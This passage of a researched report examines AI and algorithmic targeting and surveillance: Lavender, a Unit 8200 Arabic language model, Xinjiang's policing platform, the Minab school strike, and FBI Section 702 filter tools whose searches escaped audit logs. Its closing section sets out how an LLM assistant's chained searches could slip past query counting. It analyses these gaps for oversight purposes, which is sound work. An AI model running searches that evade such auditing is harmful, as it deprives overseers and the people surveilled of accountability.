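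The army said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also said it weighs the expected harm to civilians before each strike.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. A program can gather data as a search engine does, and the legal problem depends on what analysts do afterwards. But the denial that any program predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with a talk that the Guardian reported in April 2024. The head of AI at Unit 8200 told a Tel Aviv audience in 2023 how his team had found unknown members of a militant group. They started from the known members, calculated features of the people around them, ranked the results and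 set a threshold. He added that people made the final decisions.

The officers' account of the reviews is harder to assess. Fortune (2024) could not verify it, and one officer's figure of 20 seconds cannot show how long reviews took across the army. But the army has not published review times or results that would contradict it. Ben Kimon (2026), in *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט*, reports that a film revived the argument in September 2026, and that the army flatly rejects the film's claim that commanders approved strikes they expected to kill hundreds of bystanders.

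### Unit 8200's language model

In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, revealed that Unit 8200 was building an LLM. The unit had trained it on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations between Palestinians. Much of the intercepted material was small talk, such as one person telling another to come outside, which has no intelligence value but teaches a model how people speak. Veterans of the unit had objected to the surveillance in their 2014 refusal letter.

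Officers would ask the LLM questions about particular people. Ori Goshen runs AI21 Labs, an Israeli company whose employees worked on the project as reservists. He said an officer could use such a model to find out whether two people had ever met, but that LLMs' answers often make no sense.

Three security sources confirmed the project. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist who said he oversaw it, had already described it in public, according to the Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. He told a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv that when ChatGPT appeared, his colleagues imagined replacing intelligence officers with AI agents that would read everything every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. OpenAI would not let the unit install its model on an internal network. The models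 available then could handle formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, so the unit set out to collect all the Arabic that Israel had ever recorded.

The insiders' worries came largely from smaller models the army was already using. Sources told +972 Magazine that these models transcribe and translate calls, pick out people who express anger at the occupation, and have predicted who might throw stones during a raid. Commanders who don't know Arabic can now read the translations and choose suspects themselves. One source said that sometimes a commander simply wants 100 arrests a month. Several said a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months, can be renewed, and requires no charge or trial.

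The sources were therefore less concerned about accuracy than about the number of arrests. But the two are connected, because a commander with a monthly target has little reason to question a translation. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker after Facebook's software translated his caption "good morning" as "attack them". Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police released him within hours, since anyone who knew Arabic could see the mistake. A model's conclusion that a man is likely to throw stones would be much harder to disprove.

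The army told +972 Magazine that it uses technology through "a rigorous process led by professionals". It gave the Jerusalem Post a fuller reply, saying it could not discuss how it processes information because the subject was too sensitive. Neither reply included an error rate.

The unit was still training the model in late 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether anyone had used it on a real case. Little has emerged since. Microsoft's withdrawal of some services concerned storage and commercial AI tools, not this model. Al Jazeera's *أسرار "السحابة العسكرية" التي تقود عدوان إسرائيل على لبنان وإيران*, drawing on Haaretz, reports that in 2026 the army acknowledged for the first time that its AI infrastructure supports attacks in Iran and Lebanon as well as defence. That infrastructure transcribes radio traffic and helps identify targets, but it is not publicly known whether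 it includes the LLM. No known arrest or death can so far be attributed to the model.

### The Xinjiang platform

Since about 2016, police in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live, have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide whom to investigate. The Chinese government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, in what it calls a campaign against extremism.

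*China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that connects officers to the platform and reverse-engineered it with help from Cure53, a German security company. Officers used the app to record details such as a person's height, blood type, car and religious habits. The platform combined these with data from checkpoints, cameras and phones, then sent officers the names of people to investigate. A person could attract attention by using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, having WhatsApp on a phone or driving someone else's car.

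Many of these rules were simple. For example, if the driver was not the car's registered owner, the platform prompted an officer to find out why. Human Rights Watch saw the app but not the central servers, which may have run more complicated analysis. But an officer could easily understand the reasons the app showed.

In one week of June 2017, the platform identified 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a classified police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019 as part of the *China Cables*. Officials detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", meaning the detention camps, and placing another 706 in criminal detention.

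The bulletin gives no error rate, and it is hard to say what would count as an error. Local officials investigated the names, so a human was involved in each case. But under another leaked bulletin, about people with ties abroad, officials had to send people for training if they could not rule out links to terrorism. Almost nobody can prove that they have no such link, and officials took more of a risk by letting someone go than by sending them.

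One case from Xinjiang has come close to a full audit. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The platform had flagged one detainee, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T, for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister. The platform had recorded the calls correctly, down to the second, but they did not justify detention.

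The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents fabrications and said the centres were schools that taught job skills and prevented terrorism. Chinese officials have also said that governments everywhere use big data for public security and that Xinjiang's measures do not target any ethnic group. Experts who examined the documents for the consortium judged them authentic, partly because a senior official's signature matched known examples. The account of the app is also hard to dismiss because it is based on the police's own software.

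### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media give a higher toll. The suspect in this case was a building, which the main American intelligence database still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

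The military fed that listing into Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders plan strikes. The school came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that Maven had cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally reviewed each target, but the officials did not say how long anyone spent on this one. Nobody from the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian deaths reviewed it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of those units, cutting the team at Central Command, which ran the attack, from ten people to one.

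The listing was years out of date. Commercial satellite pictures show that walls separated the school from the military base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that officials had relied on a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. An image that old would date from about 2019, when the pitch was already visible from space, so either the image was poor or somebody misread it.

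Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says that databases also contained alerts about badly outdated intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

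Bloomberg's sources nevertheless list overreliance on AI among the causes. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, and the officials could not explain why they expected this. Their error was a mistaken belief about the software, though it resembles automation bias. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. The addition suggests that such a check was feasible, but it does not prove that Maven malfunctioned in February.

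None of this justifies attributing the strike to an AI error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school. Nor has anyone reported that Maven misidentified the building from a current image. A wrong database entry could have put the school on a list that people compiled by hand. The software may have contributed by making it possible to approve more than 1,000 targets so quickly that nobody noticed the entry was wrong, but the administration demanded an attack on that scale.

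The Pentagon has not published its findings. An officer submitted an initial report in April 2026. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay the report's release until after the elections. It was still secret on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the Pentagon to hand it over.

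The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews the whole body of relevant intelligence after a notable strike, but Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July. One US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Meanwhile, Central Command restricted what investigators had learned to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not use it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than in whether a person or a machine decides.

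### The Chinese ship

The clearest reported case of a mistaken AI inference also comes from the Iran war, though nobody was killed. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the cargo of a Chinese ship. The chatbot combined public material with classified signals intelligence and wrongly inferred that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to format this as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's reporting, says military aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look and stopped the operation.

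CNN relied on unnamed sources, could not find out what the ship was carrying, and got no comment from the Pentagon. If the account is right, it closely resembles the freight agent's case. The intelligence report looked ordinary, so readers had no reason to suspect that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Officials found the mistake in time once they examined the claim. The analyst could have checked the inference before sending it out, but did not.

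### Inference, threshold or policy

In Xinjiang, being able to trace the systems' conclusions to their sources would have changed very little, because the harm came from the policy. The reasons for those conclusions were often plain, and the police detained people anyway. In Minab, the false claim was a database entry that investigators have since traced. The reported causes are haste, ignored warnings and a correction that never reached the right database.

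Lavender is a more mixed case. If the officers are right, commanders set a loose threshold, accepted a 10% error rate, did not require a real review and allowed many civilian deaths for each junior militant. Untraceable scores may also have contributed, because an officer who spent an hour on a target might still not have worked out why the score was high. But the officers say hardly anyone tried, so their evidence cannot show how often a careful reviewer would have failed.

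These cases probably understate the harm from untraceable inferences. They became public because missiles hit a school, or because insiders objected to a policy and leaked it. Nobody is likely to leak the file of a freight agent who loses a contract or a visa because a model linked him to a missile network.

Better records could separate the causes. To judge the threshold, an investigator would need a dated log of each setting, who chose it, how many names it produced and how many of those later proved wrong. If, say, only 100 of Lavender's 3,700 errors were among its 5,000 highest scorers, a threshold that kept only those 5,000 would have avoided 97% of the errors, but the army would also have lost 28,400 correct names. If the errors were spread evenly through the list, 500 of the top 5,000 would be wrong, and a stricter threshold would have shortened the list without making it more reliable.

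To find out whether the inferences were untraceable, the investigator could give a sample of files to a new team with plenty of time, without telling them which names were wrong. If the new team found most of the errors, the original reviewers had needed more time or better instructions, but if it missed most of them even with all the material available, the problem would lie in the inferences. The original review logs would also help, since they would show which documents each officer opened, for how long, and how often anyone rejected a name.

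In the Minab case, the military could add the analyst's 2019 note to the main database and rerun the target selection. If the school dropped off the list, the missing connection between the two databases mattered a great deal. If the school stayed on, Maven or the people using it had given too little weight to evidence that the site had changed. The log of stale-data alerts should also show who dismissed them and under what orders.

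Evidence about policy comes from orders, such as arrest targets, limits on civilian deaths and rules on what to do when doubt remains, and from how people were treated when a system had described them correctly. Ms T's file, for example, accurately records four phone calls and shows that she was detained.

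## Do overseers see the searches that are run? The FBI filter tools

An investigator can reconstruct a decision from logs only if the logs are complete. The Justice Department audits the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data, but only those on a list that the FBI keeps. For about ten years, FBI staff could also find a particular American's messages by using a filter that did not add the search to the list.

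### A search that looked like sorting

Suppose an FBI analyst investigating the missile network searches for the foreign buyer's phone number and gets 400 calls and messages. Because the buyer is a foreigner, the rules on searches for Americans do not apply. The FBI's main database for intercepts then lets the analyst choose from a list of "participants", the people who communicated with the target. He can use a search bar or a drop-down menu that also shows how often each person appears. He picks the American freight agent's number and gets the agent's 40 calls.

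If he had typed that number into the main search box, he would have needed a written justification and a lawyer's approval. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) explains that the database did not prompt users for either when they used the filter, or record each use of the filter.

The Justice Department decided that using this filter counted as a new search because of how the database worked, although people do not normally think of sorting results that way. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), choosing a participant made the database search the raw intercepts again, with that person's account as a search term. The staff of PCLOB, the privacy board, add that this second search nearly always returned a subset of the first search's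 results.

### How the Justice Department found it

The filter dated from 2014. The Justice Department lawyers who audit the FBI's searches have no access to the database, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it when they visit a field office. On one such visit, in August 2024, they noticed the filter. They promptly told the surveillance court, which ordered further reports. In February 2025 the lawyers concluded that using the filter was itself a search, and the FBI switched it off that month.

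The court described the problem in its opinion of 18 March 2025, which approved the programme for another year. The public could read about it only in September, when the government released a redacted copy. ODNI (2025) said in its announcement that the FBI's compliance seemed to be improving, but did not mention the filter. By then or soon afterwards, the FBI had rebuilt the filter so that each use counts as a search and brings up the usual prompts. The Justice Department approved the new version, and the FBI switched it back on.

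Oversight partly worked here. Lawyers from outside the FBI found the problem, the court heard about it quickly, and the filter was off within about six months. But nobody could have found the problem by auditing the FBI's list. The lawyers had to watch someone use the filter, which was ten years old by then. Inspectors who can log in to an agency's systems themselves, as Britain's can, would have had a better chance of finding the problem sooner.

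### The secret opinion of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved the programme for another year but again objected to filter tools. The opinion is still secret, so most of what the public knows about it comes from the press.

The firmest evidence comes from unclassified government talking points quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). According to the talking points, the court found that certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies" and gave the government until 16 April to appeal or fix the problem. An unnamed source told Nextgov/FCW that the judge was concerned about filters used by the FBI, the NSA and other agencies.

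The New York Times is the only source for other details, including the order to rebuild the tools and the finding that narrowing results to one American counts as a search for that person. The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability to Use Notorious Spy* (2026) relays the newspaper's later report that the ruling covers the FBI, the CIA and the NSA, and that the Justice Department was appealing. The outcome of any appeal is not public.

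It is also unclear which FBI tool the court meant. It could be the rebuilt filter, but the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) interprets the press reports as describing a second, similar tool that the FBI had kept using, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. This reading would fit better with PCLOB's statement that the rebuilt filter now records every use.

If the New York Times is right, the 2026 ruling goes further than the Justice Department's finding a year earlier. The department objected because the database ran a new search. The court's reported reasoning would apply even if the software only rearranged results the analyst already had.

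Senator Wyden, who has read the opinion, wrote to colleagues on 3 June that it describes "serious abuses" of Section 702 that affect Americans' rights, and that he had set out the details in a classified letter (Wyden, 2026). "Serious abuses" suggests something worse than missing paperwork, but Wyden is a longstanding critic of the programme, and outsiders cannot check his description.

The government had until 13 September, 180 days after the ruling, to declassify the opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. Attorney General Todd Blanche told senators in July that he expected to meet the deadline, according to IBTimes UK, but he missed it. On 26 October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded the opinion's release and asked for an explanation by 6 November that named the officials responsible. In late November the opinion was still secret, and EPIC had sued the Director of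 National Intelligence's office to obtain it.

### What the compliance figures leave out

The government's published figures look reassuring:

| Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with the rules | April to November 2024 | PCLOB |
| 98.66% complied | April 2024 to April 2025 | DOJ Office of the Inspector General |
| 98.9% complied | Fact sheet of 25 March 2026 | IBTimes UK |
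| 57,094 searches for Americans | Year to November 2023 | PCLOB |
| 5,518 searches | Year to November 2024 | PCLOB |
| 7,413 searches | Year to November 2025 | PCLOB |

The government issued the fact sheet eight days after the court's secret ruling and did not mention the court's objections.

All these figures are based on searches that the FBI itself identified as searches for Americans. The auditors check whether each search had a good reason and the right approval. They cannot check a search that is missing from the records, so a high compliance rate does not show that the records are complete.

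Counting the missing searches could greatly lower the compliance rate. Suppose auditors review 5,518 searches and find that 74 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.66%. If FBI staff had also used the filter 1,000 times to pick out Americans, without approval or a written reason, the combined rate would be 84%. With 5,518 such uses, it would be 49%. These numbers are invented, and the real rate can't be calculated because the database did not record how often people used the filter.

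The drop from 57,094 searches to 5,518 is uncertain for the same reason. The Brennan Center calls the true number for 2024 "unknown and likely unknowable". There is no evidence that people switched to the filter to avoid the new paperwork, and the drop may be largely real. FBI staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that colleagues found the forms burdensome and worried about "FISA jail", their name for the penalties for an improper search. But Justice Department auditors told PCLOB they had heard that some staff were reading through intercepts by hand instead of searching them, which would lower the count without necessarily protecting anyone's privacy.

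The count rose by about a third in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Some of the rise may be due to the rebuilt filter, because its uses are now included in the count, but the FBI has not published a breakdown.

Counting searches helps overseers ask questions. The FBI separately counts "sensitive" searches, such as those for politicians, journalists and religious groups, and the total rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Without those records, Wyden could not have cited the increase in his June letter, in which he said that the FBI had refused to explain it.

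### The more favourable account

PCLOB's staff judged that the filter had probably done little harm to privacy. An analyst who lawfully searched for the buyer could already read all 400 results, including the freight agent's forty calls. The filter saved him from scrolling through the rest. The FBI also receives raw communications from only about 3% of Section 702 targets, those relevant to its open national security investigations.

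The missing records also have an innocent explanation. Congress did not define a query until 2018, four years after the filter appeared, and the FBI had no reason to record uses of the filter because it did not regard them as searches. The Justice Department concluded that if the first search was proper, most of the filtered searches probably had an adequate reason too. It found no sign that anyone had used the filter to look for evidence of ordinary crimes, which the rules now largely forbid, or to run improper sensitive searches.

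The FBI's wider compliance record had also improved. In reviews of 17 FBI divisions, the Justice Department found that only 0.9% of 19,364 searches lacked a proper basis. After the 2024 reforms, the mistakes in searches for Americans were mostly administrative, such as typing errors. Several FBI witnesses shared the PCLOB staff's worry that agents now search too little. In a post supporting renewal of the programme, The Volokh Conspiracy says PCLOB's report "demystifies" the dispute over the filter.

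This account is persuasive about what the analyst was allowed to see, but less so about what he was likely to look at. Few people would read all 400 messages, but the filter let him turn an inquiry about the buyer into one about the freight agent, a step for which he is legally expected to write down a reason. The lack of evidence of misuse is also only weakly reassuring, because the records that might have shown it did not exist.

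PCLOB's staff published their report on 2 April 2026, about two weeks after the secret ruling, but they assessed the procedures the court had approved in 2025. Their favourable conclusion therefore does not address the court's newer objections. If the problem is as minor as the government's talking points imply, the government could strengthen its case by releasing the opinion.

### Renewing the law without the opinion

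Congress has been deciding whether to renew Section 702 while the opinion remains secret. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal until 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed the next day. Democrats had refused to support the extension while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting Director of National Intelligence.

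Collection can continue until 17 March 2027 under the same secret ruling that criticised the filters. Phone and internet companies still have to hand over communications, and a company that refuses could be fined $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director wrote to Congress asking it to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some supporters want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expects the incoming Democratic majority to insist on reforms. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the intelligence committee, said attaching the renewal to a larger bill was the only way to pass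 it this year, while Senator Dick Durbin doubted it could pass at all. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November.

Civil liberties groups oppose that plan because members would have no separate vote on requiring warrants. They also warned in their letter to Congress that AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data on a large scale, as Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026) reported.

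Members of Congress can read the opinion in a secure room. After reading it, Representative Thomas Massie, a longtime opponent of warrantless searches, kept his position but explained it differently. He said the opinion raised serious concerns about the FBI and that he had to vote no, but he could not tell voters what the concerns were.

### Why ordinary filters matter for AI

Nothing public shows that any of these filters uses AI. The filter the court described in 2025 had a menu and a search bar, like the filters on a shopping website. It matters here because the rules were written on the assumption that a person who wanted an American's messages would type the American's details into a search box. The filter let people select the same messages another way, and the safeguards did not apply.

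The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has also dealt with software that searches automatically. One FBI system ran standing alerts that labelled intercepts, and the court said the alerts "potentially involved queries". One alert was supposed to label empty messages but sometimes labelled messages that contained information. The deletion software could then treat a labelled message as one that a person had reviewed, and keep it longer than the rules allowed. The FBI switched off that alert in October 2024 but could not work out which labels the alerts had added. The court thought the harm to privacy was probably small.

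In another case, an NSA system could automatically search Section 702 data for phone numbers and other identifiers that the agency was already monitoring under Executive Order 12333, the order on surveillance abroad. Nobody confirmed that each search met the Section 702 standard. The government argued that the searches complied anyway and that suspending them would seriously weaken the NSA's reporting. In March 2025 the court found that the government had not fully supported its conclusion and ordered it to provide more information. Judges can therefore question automated searches if someone tells them about the searches.

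An LLM assistant would make such searches much harder to count. Suppose the FBI analyst asks one who has been helping the buyer obtain machine parts:

1. The assistant searches for the buyer's number and retrieves the same 400 calls and messages.
2. It picks the eight people who talk to him most, including the freight agent, and runs a search for each person's communications.
3. It runs five more searches on each of the eight, looking for payments, customs problems, delays, other names and any mention of what the parts are for.
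4. It searches for a nickname that appeared in two of the calls.

That makes 1 + 8 + 40 + 1 = 50 searches for one question, six of them about the freight agent, an American. The FBI's published figures count each different search term once, however many times people use it. If the assistant used the agent's phone number in all six searches, the FBI would count them as one instead of six.

Engineers could also have designed the assistant to load the buyer's 400 calls and messages at once and compare them without searching the database again. It would then have run one search for a foreigner and none for Americans. The analyst might read much the same paragraph about the freight agent under either design.

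The court's 2026 ruling, as the press describes it, might cover an assistant that narrowed those 400 results to the freight agent's calls. But an LLM can read all the results and write more about the agent than about anyone else without a separate narrowing step, so there may be no point at which the software could stop and ask for approval. The analyst also could not have given a reason beforehand for looking at the agent, because he first heard of the agent when he read the answer.

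Logging every retrieval would solve part of this problem, but it could produce more records than the FBI can audit. If 500 analysts each asked five questions a day for 250 days a year, and each answer involved six searches for Americans, the FBI would have 3.75 million searches to audit, about 500 times the number it counted in 2025. Its auditing team has seven people. The FBI recorded a similar number of searches for Americans, about 3.2 million, in the first half of 2021. Almost all of them came from a few large batches run by one person who was looking for potential victims of a Russian cyber operation.

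An agency could count people instead. For each question, the log would list every American whose messages the assistant retrieved or whom its answer described. The freight agent would appear once, however the assistant was built, and an auditor could ask why he was there. The software would first have to identify him as an American, and FBI staff sometimes get this wrong. In a single quarterly report in December 2024, the government told the court about 56 searches for Americans that the FBI had recorded as searches for foreigners.
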